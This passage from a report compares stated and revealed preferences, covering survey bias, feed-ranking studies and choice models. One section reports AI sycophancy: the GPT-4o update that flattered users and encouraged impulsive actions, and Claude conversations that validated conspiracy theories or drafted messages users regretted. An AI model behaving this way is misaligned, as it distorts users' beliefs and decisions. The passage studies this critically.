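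| Carson and colleagues | 83 studies, 616 comparisons | Values inferred from behaviour | Average 0.89, median 0.75 |

List and Gallet's average ratio of hypothetical to real values is close to that of Murphy and colleagues. The median in Murphy and colleagues is much lower than the average because a few extreme cases raise the average. Nine ratios of 1.35 and one of 13.85 would give the same median (1.35) and average (2.6). Someone planning a survey should therefore expect a moderate overstatement, with a small chance of a very large one, and dividing every answer by 3 would usually overcorrect.

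Murphy and colleagues were also stricter than List and Gallet, including only studies that used the same method for the hypothetical and the real version, because a change of method could itself cause a difference. When they rechecked List and Gallet's data, they found that one conclusion, about questions that ask how much compensation people would accept, depended on two observations from a single study. The ratios in that study were at least 17 times the average of the others. List and Gallet's finding that people overstate less for private goods than for public ones held up.

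Murphy and colleagues suggest that the bias may not matter much for small amounts. They predict a ratio of hypothetical to real values of about 1 when people say $10 and about 2 when they say $32.50. But their simplest model predicts 1.84 at $7.18, so the conclusion about small amounts depends on the choice of model. Part of the pattern may also arise because people who name too high a figure by mistake end up among the high answers, which makes high answers look more biased.

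Researchers disagree on whether choosing between options reduces the bias compared with naming a price. Murphy and colleagues found less bias in choice-based formats, and Penn and Hu found less in choice experiments. Schmidt and Bijmolt pooled 77 studies in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*. According to Haghani and colleagues, the overall ratio of hypothetical to real willingness to pay in that analysis was only about 1.2, but indirect methods such as choice experiments produced more overstatement than direct questions.

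The size of the bias also depends on the type of decision. Haghani and colleagues report significant bias in 12 of 14 transport studies and strong evidence of it in 11 of 18 consumer studies, but little or none in 7 of 10 health studies. In transport, hypothetical answers often understate value rather than overstating it. Drivers in the United States and Denmark put a lower value on saving time in surveys than their behaviour on real roads implied.

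### Why Carson and colleagues found no overstatement

Carson and colleagues studied quasi-public goods, which include outdoor recreation. A day at a free lake has no market price, so economists infer its value from what visitors spend to get there. They may also infer the value of clean air from house prices.

These estimates depend on assumptions, such as the value of travel time. Suppose people say that a day at the lake is worth $18 to them, and the drive costs $12 and takes two hours. In a simple version of the method, an analyst who values an hour of travel at $4 infers that the day is worth $20, so the ratio of stated to revealed value is 0.9. At $10 an hour, the inferred value is $32 and the ratio is 0.56. If the analyst ignores time altogether, the ratio is 1.5. The same survey answers can therefore appear to understate or overstate the day's value.

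A ratio near 1 therefore shows that two imperfect methods agree, which is weaker evidence than agreement with actual payments. Murphy and colleagues make this distinction, but they describe the 0.89 as a correlation, whereas Carson and colleagues report it as an average ratio. A correlation could be high even if every answer were double what it should be, because it would show only that people who state high values tend to have high inferred values.

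Values inferred from behaviour aren't necessarily better than stated ones. Abdel Haq and colleagues give the example of estimating the value of a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. People who take those jobs may care less about the danger than others do, and the jobs differ from safer ones in other ways that affect pay.

Even in experiments with real money, participants often know that researchers are watching them, and spending money in a classroom made to look like a shop differs from ordinary shopping. Wuyang Hu, who co-wrote the 2018 synthesis, told Crane that even a twofold gap could be an underestimate for this reason. In a second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues count only seven studies that judged choice experiments against behaviour observed without interference. Most studies instead used laboratory or survey choices that had some real consequence.

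### Surveys that came close

Some surveys predict real decisions well. Certain Swiss municipalities used to let residents vote on individual citizenship applications, which allowed Hainmueller and colleagues (2015) to compare what influenced real votes with what influenced answers about hypothetical applicants. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, cite that study as evidence that careful survey questions can predict actual choices. They also cite Mas and Pallais (2017) and Wiswall and Zafar (2018), whose estimates of how much pay workers would give up for other job features were similar whether they came from surveys or from actual choices.

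Hypothetical answers may match real decisions in these tasks because voters and job seekers also compare a few described features in real life, and because most people know what it is like to work certain hours. The results give less reason to trust hypothetical answers about products that nobody has used.

Health researchers have compared choice experiments with real decisions about vaccines, screening, medicines and insurance. In one study reviewed by Haghani and colleagues, doctors weighed the features of alcoholism drugs in a survey much as they did when prescribing, apart from a difference in scale. But surveys predict who will accept a treatment better than they predict who will decline it. In an invented example, a survey predicts that 90 of 100 people will accept a vaccine, and 70 do, including 66 of the 90. The survey correctly identified 94% of those who accepted, but only six of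 the 30 who declined. A clinic that ordered 90 doses would have 20 left over.

The health studies may also make surveys look more accurate than they are. All ten compared each person's survey choices with the same person's real choices, and people try to be consistent. An environmental study in the same review found a larger bias when different people made the hypothetical and real choices. Murphy and colleagues also found less bias when the same people made both, though this result depended somewhat on their model.

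### Why people's answers differ from their decisions

People may overstate what they would pay because they don't actually have to pay it. A person who says she would pay $20 a month for an assistant doesn't have to think about her rent or the subscriptions she already has. She may also put little effort into her answer if she thinks it won't affect any real decision.

People who want to look good tend to give answers that seem admirable. In one experiment, people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but showed no significant bias about a voucher for themselves. *Unraveling hypothetical bias in discrete choice experiments*, a study of grocery shoppers, found that people's wish to signal their values biased their answers to direct questions about features with public benefits. This can change the ranking, since people overstate how much they value some features and not others.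 Someone who knows that a researcher will read her choices may pick the AI answer that presents both sides, even if at home she prefers the one that agrees with her. Using real money won't necessarily remove this bias, because donating in front of a researcher can feel good too.

Strategic answering means misstating a preference to influence the outcome. Whether people overstate or understate depends on what they think the survey is for. Someone who believes that a company will use her answer to set a price may name a low figure. Drivers who oppose a toll road may always pick the free route in a survey about it. But someone who wants a public park and expects others to pay for it may exaggerate how much she values it. A researcher who assumes that people always overstate will correct some answers in the wrong direction.

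People may also be honestly uncertain about what they would choose. In a laboratory experiment on unexpected delays, people valued avoiding a hypothetical wait only 70% as much as one they actually had to sit through, though the tasks were otherwise identical. This may be because it is hard to predict how unpleasant a wait will be. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) found that models of the bias improved substantially when they included how familiar the task was and what cues people had from its context. People answering questions about a future AI system have little experience to draw on.

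People can answer honestly and accurately, then act differently because of new constraints. A woman may want an assistant at $20 a month in March, then lose her job in April or learn that her employer has banned it. Markets also change as people learn. One study used a choice experiment to predict market shares, and its predictions were very accurate at first, but later shares followed patterns that the experiment couldn't reproduce. In a study of retirement by Méango and colleagues, people's stated chances of working implied that poor health had a larger effect on work than their later behaviour implied. Such a gap doesn't by itself show that people answered carelessly or dishonestly.

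### Remedies and how well they work

Penn and Hu, as reported by Crane, estimated how much three common remedies reduce the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Telling people about this bias before they answer reduced the gap by 41%, making the questions consequential reduced it by 95%, and asking people how certain they were reduced it by 99%. If people would otherwise say $30 and pay $20, the stated amount would fall to about $25.90, $20.50 and $20.10 respectively. Penn and Hu got these figures by comparing studies that differed in many ways, so the remedies may reduce the gap much less in a new survey.

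A question is **consequential** if people believe their answer can affect what they pay or what happens. Haghani and colleagues describe an experiment on public goods whose results suggest that people answer truthfully if they see more than a weak chance of influencing policy. A developer could tell participants that their answers will help set the default length of an assistant's replies, if this is true.

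Raising the stakes can also give people a reason to mislead. People asked what a subscription should cost have a reason to answer low, in the hope of bringing the price down. Naming a price and asking whether the person would buy at that price works better, as long as she believes her answer won't change it.

One remedy for hypothetical bias is to warn respondents about it, a technique called "cheap talk". A typical script explains that people tend to exaggerate in surveys, suggests why, and asks them to answer as if the choice were real. In one food study, this reduced the bias without removing it. In another, most of the reductions were not statistically significant, and in a third, the warning helped only people who thought the task was easy. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that warnings work better for public goods, when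 the bias is large, and when combined with other remedies or a reminder of the respondent's budget.

Warning respondents that people tend to overstate can seem more effective than it is. Only about half of the 56 tests of remedies that Haghani and colleagues reviewed compared answers with a real or more realistic choice. The rest counted a lower stated amount as an improvement. But a warning could lower everyone's answers, including those that were accurate or already too low. Answers in surveys about travel time are often too low.

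In a certainty follow-up, the researcher asks how sure the person is of each answer, for example on a scale from 0 to 10, and counts an uncertain "yes" as a "no". Suppose 60 of 100 people say they would subscribe, while 40 of 100 in a similar group do when the offer is real. If 40 of the 60 rate their certainty at 8 or more and 28 at 9 or more, a cut-off of 8 removes the bias. But the researcher knows to use 8 only because she has the group with the real offer. Without that group, she might pick 9 and underestimate demand by 12 people.

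Haghani and colleagues found no consensus on how a choice model should use people's certainty about their answers. One study showed that the wrong method could make hypothetical bias worse. In another, accounting for uncertainty raised the estimated value of flood protection, although researchers expect people to overstate what they would pay for public goods. People's certainty ratings can also depend on irrelevant information.

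To reduce hypothetical bias, some researchers have participants unscramble sentences about honesty before the survey. This appeared to remove the bias in one food study but had no significant effect on price sensitivity in a study of environmental policy. Another approach is to ask participants what other people would pay, since guessing that others are selfish doesn't make the participant look bad.

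The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% say they would subscribe and the average prediction was 20%, those who said "yes" get the bonus. People tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so those who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do. In theory, this gives the honest answer the best chance of a bonus. Among the grocery shoppers, both the truth serum and indirect questions reduced the bias but did not remove it.

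The most direct remedy is to carry out a random subset of the choices with real money, as in the Facebook experiment. In a study of a new music streaming service, choices with real consequences predicted participants' own behavior five months after launch better than hypothetical choices did. But in an experiment where researchers set the value of each option, many participants failed to pick the options that paid them most, and using real money didn't help.

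Researchers can act on a participant's choice only if the option exists or they can build it. When paying everyone costs too much, they can give a randomly selected group the real choice and use the results to correct everyone else's hypothetical answers. If the hypothetical group says it would pay $30 on average and the real group pays $20, they can divide hypothetical answers to similar questions by 1.5. They should run this check for each important feature, because people may exaggerate how much they value privacy more than how much they value speed.

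### Differences between countries

Hypothetical bias can differ between groups of people, which can make their preferences look more different than they are. In one study of a public good, men's bias was three times as large as women's. Suppose that people in two countries would each pay $10 for a better assistant, but overstate this by a factor of 1.2 in the first country and 2 in the second, so they say $12 and $20. A developer building a global preference model who divides both answers by an average ratio of 1.5 gets $8 and $13.33, and wrongly concludes that people in the second country value the assistant far more.

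In a multinational experiment published in 2008, Ehmke, Lusk and List found that hypothetical bias depended on location. Comparing separate studies from different countries can't establish this, because the studies also differ in method and subject. An Australian study, for example, found that people valued time on public transport more highly in a survey than in real choices, the opposite of the result for American and Danish drivers. The difference could come from the country, the mode of transport or the questionnaire.

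Kosfeld and colleagues later found that hypothetical choices predicted paid ones in all five countries they studied, which is more encouraging for ranking people by generosity. But a survey can predict which people are more generous and still exaggerate everyone's generosity, by different amounts in each country.

Hypothetical bias is likely to differ between populations for several reasons. People who trust that a survey will influence policy may answer differently from people who assume that officials will ignore it. Populations also differ in which answers make someone look good and in how much experience people have with the product. The real payments may not be comparable either. If participants in one country doubt that the researchers will pay, their "real" choices are partly hypothetical, and the bias there will look smaller than it is.

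A project that needs to compare amounts should run both the hypothetical and the real version in every country, with stakes of similar local value. This requires a large sample, because comparing the gap between hypothetical and real answers across two countries combines the sampling error from both. If 60% of people in each country say yes in the hypothetical version and 40% in the real one, the difference between the two countries' gaps has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points with 200 people per version in each country, and about 6 points with 1,000. A project that can't recruit that many people can compare how people in each country rank the options, which is safer as long as the hypothetical bias affects all the options about equally.

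## When clicks, ratings and usage differ from what people say they want

Researchers who study hypothetical bias usually treat the real decision as correct and the survey answer as the mistake. This makes sense when people think about a decision and live with the consequences, as they do with a vaccine. It makes less sense when someone opens an app to read one message and is still scrolling an hour later. She chose to stay, but she may later wish she had done something else.

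Platforms record engagement, such as clicks, likes, shares and time spent. A company that learns only from engagement won't find out whether people would endorse their own behaviour on reflection.

### Two selves and one record of choices

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a model in which people can consume more and be worse off. It starts with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that she loves chips and refills the bowl may not be helping her, though refilling a bowl of salad would be fine.

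In the model, an impulsive self and a deliberate self share one person's choices. The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen. The deliberate self thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the person's real ones. While she is interested, each post is worth v to her on average, but she gives up W, the value of spending that time elsewhere. After each post, she stays interested with probability q. With probability p, the post also hooks the impulsive self, who moves on to the next one before the deliberate self can decide to leave. She may therefore keep scrolling after she has lost interest, and each extra post costs her W and gives her nothing. On average:

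Net benefit of a visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Posts viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

Suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8. She stays interested for 1/0.2 = 5 posts and gains 0.5 from each, or 2.5 in total. If the impulsive self never takes over, she leaves at that point. If p is 0.5, she views one more post on average, which costs her 1. Her visits are now 20% longer, and she gets 40% less out of them. The table compares this with other changes a platform could make (the numbers are invented):

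| The posts | p | q | v | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Harder to stop viewing | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Harder to stop viewing, but also better | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to stop viewing | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

With three of these feeds, she views six posts per visit, so the platform can't tell from visit length whether she is better or worse off than before. With the last feed, she would view eight posts and lose 0.5 per visit, so the deliberate self, foreseeing this, stays away.

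Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform only makes its posts harder to stop viewing, engagement is highest when the user's benefit has fallen to zero. Here that happens when p is about 0.71 and she views 7.5 posts per visit. The platform would see engagement rise with every change up to that point, but if it went any further, she would quit.

The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, but it fails because it infers what they want from how long they stay. Removing the profit motive therefore wouldn't solve the problem. But the model assumes, without testing, that people have two selves. It also gives no weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment, so a person who likes an idle half hour counts as worse off by definition. Finally, it assumes that people correctly predict how much they will get out of a visit. Someone who underestimates how long she will scroll could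 keep returning to a feed that makes her worse off.

### Twitter's ranking and what its users wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether a feed built on engagement matches what users say they want. They studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, using a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting whether the user would do things like reply, retweet or linger. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, so they could tell whether the algorithm favoured angry tweets or people simply followed angry accounts.

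Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they described the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was and whether it attacked the other side.

The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 each. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. The political tweets it selected left people feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

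Overall, participants wanted the tweets the algorithm chose slightly more than the latest tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted the political tweets it chose less (by 0.18). In Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a passable guide to which tweets people wanted in general, but a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

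Milli and colleagues compared two feeds and didn't match each person's answers with their clicks, so the study doesn't show that individuals clicked on the political tweets they said they didn't want. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers built a third feed from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted, out of the 20 or so they had seen. This feed was happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed had fewer tweets from the other side, and hostility fell almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore leave them hearing less from people they disagree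 with.

This side effect may depend on how the study was designed. Half the tweets in the pool came from the engagement algorithm, so the pool may have contained few polite tweets from political opponents. People could also answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", which produced many ties. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and people saw no more from their own side. An earlier study of Facebook defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by stated preferences showed people less from their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately as well as on impulse.

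### Recommending what people would ideally read

A platform can also ask people what they would ideally want. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) had 898 people rate how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to read them. The researchers used these ratings to train models that predicted both preferences for new readers. For example, the model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a celebrity paternity scandal.

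In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 articles. Most then received a recommendation from one of the two models, while a control group got a random article. The comparison below covers the 2,504 people to whom the two models would have recommended different articles. Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, so the ratings don't come only from people who were keen to read it.

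| Measure | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People were less likely to choose articles that matched their ideals and enjoyed them less, but thought more highly of them afterwards. They also said they would pay about a fifth more for a service that recommended such articles, though nobody had to pay. A company that looked only at clicks would have picked the recommendation model that left people feeling worse off.

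The benefits were modest. Even with ideal recommendations, the average answer about feeling better off was just below the middle of the scale. Each person read only one article, and someone who has just read about pensions may say that it did her good because it is supposed to. Both models learned from statements, since "actual" preferences were what people said they wanted to read. The experiment therefore compares the effects of two kinds of statement on behaviour and satisfaction.

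### Thumbs-up ratings and flattery

Developers of AI assistants face the same problem when they train on users' ratings. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

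OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of why a model update was sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models with a mix of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI didn't publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings, so they are a likely contributor but not a proven cause.

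Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went with the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

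Experiments show that people can rate flattery highly even when it affects their judgment. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the AI to treat the person's behaviour as justified and the other as unjustified. In a second experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI's verdict on it.

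People in the live conversations trusted the flattering AI more, rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. But they were also about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The experiment with imagined conflicts gave similar results.

Neither experiment included a neutral AI, so some of the difference in ratings may come from people disliking an AI that told them they were wrong rather than liking flattery. The real conflicts were also ambiguous, so some people may have been right not to apologise. That is less likely for the imagined conflicts, which the researchers took from an online forum whose readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. The experiments do show that people's ratings can favour an AI that makes them more sure of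 themselves, whether or not they have good reason to be.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in ordinary use. The study used an automated, privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over decisions that depend on their values. For example, some users asked for complete romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

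In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often to those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind than to the average conversation. These users chose to give feedback and differed in what they discussed, so the risky behaviour may not have caused the higher ratings. But a developer who rewarded every thumbs-up equally would still reward these conversations.

### Ratings, return visits and later judgment

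A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of an answer before she has acted on it, and she can't mark an answer down for flattery she hasn't noticed. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the flattering AI as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. A researcher could tell people afterwards how the AI had been set up and ask them to rate its answers again. If the ratings fell, the original ratings would partly reflect people's mistake about what they had been reading.

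Return visits come later and may involve more thought. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the deliberate self decides whether to visit, so a return visit is better evidence of benefit than a long one. But the user comes back whether her net benefit is 0.1 or 4, so a return doesn't show how large the benefit is. In practice, people also return out of habit, because of a notification, or because their files are there.

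People don't always plan to return to the option they would endorse on reflection. Readers said they were slightly more likely to return to a service that recommended what they would ideally read, but people discussing a conflict said the same about an AI that flattered them. Neither study checked whether anyone did return. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that using surveys about individual posts in a ranking can keep more users, so stated preferences and retention don't have to conflict.

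People who judge an answer later can take its consequences into account. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which people sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, and one wrote "it wasn't me". The share of positive ratings was below average in conversations where people had acted on the AI's scripts, but above average where there was only a risk that they would.

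Later judgments can be wrong too. In about 50 other cases, people came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other falsehoods that the AI had validated, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. If a developer had asked them later, they would probably have said that the AI had helped them see the truth. People can also regret following good advice. Someone who apologises on the AI's advice and gets an angry reply may blame the AI, even if apologising was right.

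A later survey also misses people who have left. Suppose an assistant advises 100 people about a quarrel. A month later, 70 of them still use it, and 40 of those say the advice helped. The developer would report that 57% of users (40 of 70) found the advice helpful. But she doesn't know what the 30 who left would say, so the share of all 100 who would say it helped could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. To narrow this range, she has to contact former users, who must have consented to this in advance.

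A project should store users' ratings, return visits and later judgments as separate, dated records. If it combines them in one satisfaction score, an assistant that flatters people into coming back may score as well as one that helps them.

### How professionals describe their use of AI

Usage records can differ from what people say even when people don't regret anything. Anthropic compared people's descriptions of how they used AI with an earlier analysis of Claude conversations in its December 2025 test of Anthropic Interviewer. The company distinguished augmentation, in which the AI works with a person on a task, from automation, in which the AI does the task itself.

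| | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals describing their own use | 65% | 35% |
| Claude conversations | 47% | 49% |

The remaining 4% of conversations were unclassified. It would be easy to conclude that people like to think they work with AI when they actually hand their work over. Anthropic lists five possible explanations:

1. The professionals and the Claude users may be different kinds of people.
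2. People may refine Claude's output after the conversation ends, so their use looks more automated than it is.
3. They may use different companies' assistants for different tasks.
4. What people report about the way they use AI may differ from what they do.
5. Professionals may see their use as more collaborative than their conversations suggest.

Only the last two would mean that people describe themselves inaccurately. The comparison can't show whether they do, because the two rows describe different people. Anthropic recruited the professionals through crowdwork platforms, though all of them had another main job. The conversations came from Claude's users in general. If the professionals use AI more collaboratively than other Claude users, both rows could be correct.

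The rows also measure different things. Anthropic classified each professional by the main role AI played for them, but classified each conversation separately. Suppose 100 people have ten conversations each. For 65 of them, 60% of conversations are collaborative, and for the other 35, only 23% are. Then 65% of people will correctly say that AI's main role is augmentation, but only 47% of all conversations will be collaborative (0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 23%). The two figures can therefore differ this much even if the same people describe themselves accurately.

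Some of the interviews give better evidence because the same person describes both what they want and what they do. All 125 creative professionals wanted to stay in control of their work, but many admitted that the AI sometimes made creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". These people knew they weren't doing what they wanted. But their accounts of their behaviour are also self-reported, and Anthropic didn't check them against what the professionals had done.

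### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists usually trust choices more than statements, partly because people overstate what they would do when nothing is at stake. People can also state ideals that they have no serious plan to act on. Suppose a man tells his assistant to make him practise French by asking him questions instead of translating, but he still asks for a translation every day. He may want to learn French and give in to convenience, or he may like the idea of speaking French but prefer to spend his time on other things. An assistant that refused to translate would help him in the first case and annoy him in the second.

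The news experiment gives this view some support. People got more enjoyment from the articles they wanted to read than from those they thought they should want to read, and enjoyment is part of a good life. The people who felt worse off after reading gossip may have been applying a standard they wouldn't want anyone to enforce.

A company that overrides people's choices for their own good is paternalistic and may be wrong about what is good for them. For example, someone who has just lost her mother may want comfort, but a developer who treats all reassurance as flattery would have its AI lecture her. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the higher ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer to others, which they don't consider harmful in itself. They also warn that an AI that substitutes its own values for a user's can disempower the user, even if the aim is to help. Kleinberg and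 colleagues don't want the host to ban chips, because something that appeals to the impulsive self can also be good for the deliberate self.

Using each person's own ideals, as Khambatta and colleagues did, is less paternalistic than having a company decide what is good for everyone. But the company still has to decide that a person's ideals should count for more than that person's clicks.

Users can decide some of this themselves. In an experiment by Schleef (2026), people made choices with the help of personalised recommendation algorithms. Their choices fit their previously measured preferences better when the algorithm served only their interests than when it was biased. They were also willing to pay for the better of two algorithms, though the amounts varied widely. Paying is also a choice, but people make it before they see a particular recommendation that might tempt them.

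A developer could use the same idea to find out how serious the man is about his French by offering him, at a quiet moment, a setting that stops the assistant from translating until the next day. If he turns it on and keeps renewing it, he probably wants the help. If he never turns it on, or cancels it after a day, his requests for translations are the better guide to what he wants.

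## Estimating one model from statements and choices

A developer who has both survey answers and recorded choices can combine them to estimate how much people value accuracy, speed and privacy in an AI assistant. The recorded choices show how much people value accuracy and speed, because the available assistants differ in both. But none of them deletes conversations at the end of each session, so only a survey can show how much people would value that. To predict what would happen if she offered this feature, the developer has to use the survey's estimate for privacy in a model of real choices. This is difficult because survey answers and real choices usually contain different amounts of noise, and noise changes the size of every coefficient, the weight that a feature has in a choice model.

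### Shared tastes, different noise

The standard solution goes back to a model that Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa published in 1990. It assumes that people have the same tastes in a survey as in real life and that only the noise differs. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of High-Speed Railway System on Inter-city Travel Behavior in Vietnam*, used a model of this kind to forecast demand for a railway that nobody had built yet. Apart from some details specific to travel, they gave each option these systematic values:

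Value in a real choice = βx + αw

Value in a survey choice = μ(βx + γz)

Here x stands for the features that appear in both sources, such as cost and travel time, and β for their coefficients. Each source may also have features of its own, w for the real choices and z for the survey, with coefficients α and γ. For example, Le and colleagues added survey-only terms for the kinds of transport a person already used, because people tended to choose those kinds again. The scale parameter μ multiplies everything on the survey side. An analyst can't estimate both scales, so she fixes the one for real choices at 1. If μ is 0.5, the random term's standard deviation is twice as large in the survey as in real choices.

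To estimate the coefficients, the analyst looks for the values that make all the decisions she observed as probable as possible. She takes the logarithm of each decision's probability and adds them up:

ln L = Σ ln P(real choice; β, α) + Σ ln P(survey choice; β, γ, μ)

Suppose she first fits a model to each source separately and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| Feature | Coefficient from real choices | Coefficient from the survey | Survey coefficient divided by 0.5 |
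|---|---|---|---|
| Five more correct answers per hundred | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Ten more seconds of waiting | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Conversations deleted after each session | Not on offer | 0.4 | 0.8 |

People's tastes are the same in the survey and in real choices, since five more correct answers make up for 20 more seconds of waiting in both. People seem to care half as much about everything in the survey because its coefficients are half as large, and a single μ of 0.5 accounts for this difference between the two columns. Dividing the survey's privacy coefficient by 0.5 converts it to the scale of real choices, where it is 0.8.

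Skipping this step would produce a poor forecast. If two assistants differ only in whether they delete conversations, a coefficient of 0.8 implies that 69% of people will choose the one that deletes them. A developer who used the survey's coefficient of 0.4 unchanged would predict 60%.

In the joint model, she estimates all of this at once. Suppose one assistant gives five more correct answers per hundred than another but takes ten seconds longer. In a real choice, its advantage is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so people pick it with probability 62%. In the survey, its advantage is half as large, 0.25, so the probability is 56%. One real choice and one survey choice of this assistant add ln 0.62 + ln 0.56, or about −1.05, to the total. Trying a different β changes both terms, so both sources influence the shared coefficients.

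Adding up the logarithms treats all the decisions as independent. When the same people supply both kinds of data, the usual margins of error will therefore be too small, as they are with repeated votes. The analyst can correct this by grouping the decisions by person when calculating the margins.

The same method works for a reward model trained on both live votes and survey comparisons. For the survey comparisons, the developer can multiply the gap between two scores by a separate μ, so that noisy answers don't shrink the gaps between all the scores. Using a single μ for each source is a simplification, because some people answer more carefully than others, and average care may also differ between countries.

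### What each source contributes

A source's influence depends on how noisy it is as well as how large it is. The earlier formula for how much one choice reveals about a coefficient applies to real choices. For a survey choice, the analyst multiplies the result by μ². When μ is 0.5, about four survey choices reveal as much as one real choice between similar options.

Alsaleh, Farooq and Patterson (2026), in *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada*, give an example in which real choices dominate. They recorded the trips of 100 people in Toronto and Montréal with a phone app, which sometimes asked whether a person would make a similar trip another way in future. After cleaning the data, they had about 14,500 trips and 622 survey choices. They estimated μ at 0.30 in a simple model and 0.28 in one that let tastes vary between people. Since 0.3² is 0.09, the 622 survey choices would have contained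 about as much information as 56 trips if the options had differed by similar amounts.

Adding the survey therefore barely changed what the researchers learned about cost and time. In the simple model, the coefficients from trips alone imply that people would pay about 28 Canadian dollars to save an hour of travel, compared with about 26 when the survey is included. A survey can contribute more when two features always go together in real life, because it can describe an assistant that is both accurate and fast even if every accurate one available is slow.

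In the Canadian study, the survey was useful mainly because it included e-scooters and shared electric bikes, which the trip records lacked. Alsaleh and colleagues conclude that people had nothing against these vehicles apart from their cost, speed and similar features. They base this on the model's constant for these vehicles, which covers everything else that people like or dislike about them and didn't differ significantly from zero. But people picked an e-scooter or electric bike in only 4% of the survey choices, or about 25 times. The constant was estimated at −1.29, which would cut the odds of choosing one to about a quarter. Its 95% confidence interval runs from odds about 18 times lower to odds 1.4 times higher, so the survey was too small to rule out a strong dislike.

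A μ below 1 shows only that the model fits survey answers less well than real choices. Alsaleh and colleagues also describe it as consistent with hypothetical bias, which is true, but people can exaggerate without lowering μ. If everyone overstated their interest in e-scooters by the same amount, the constant would rise and μ could stay the same.

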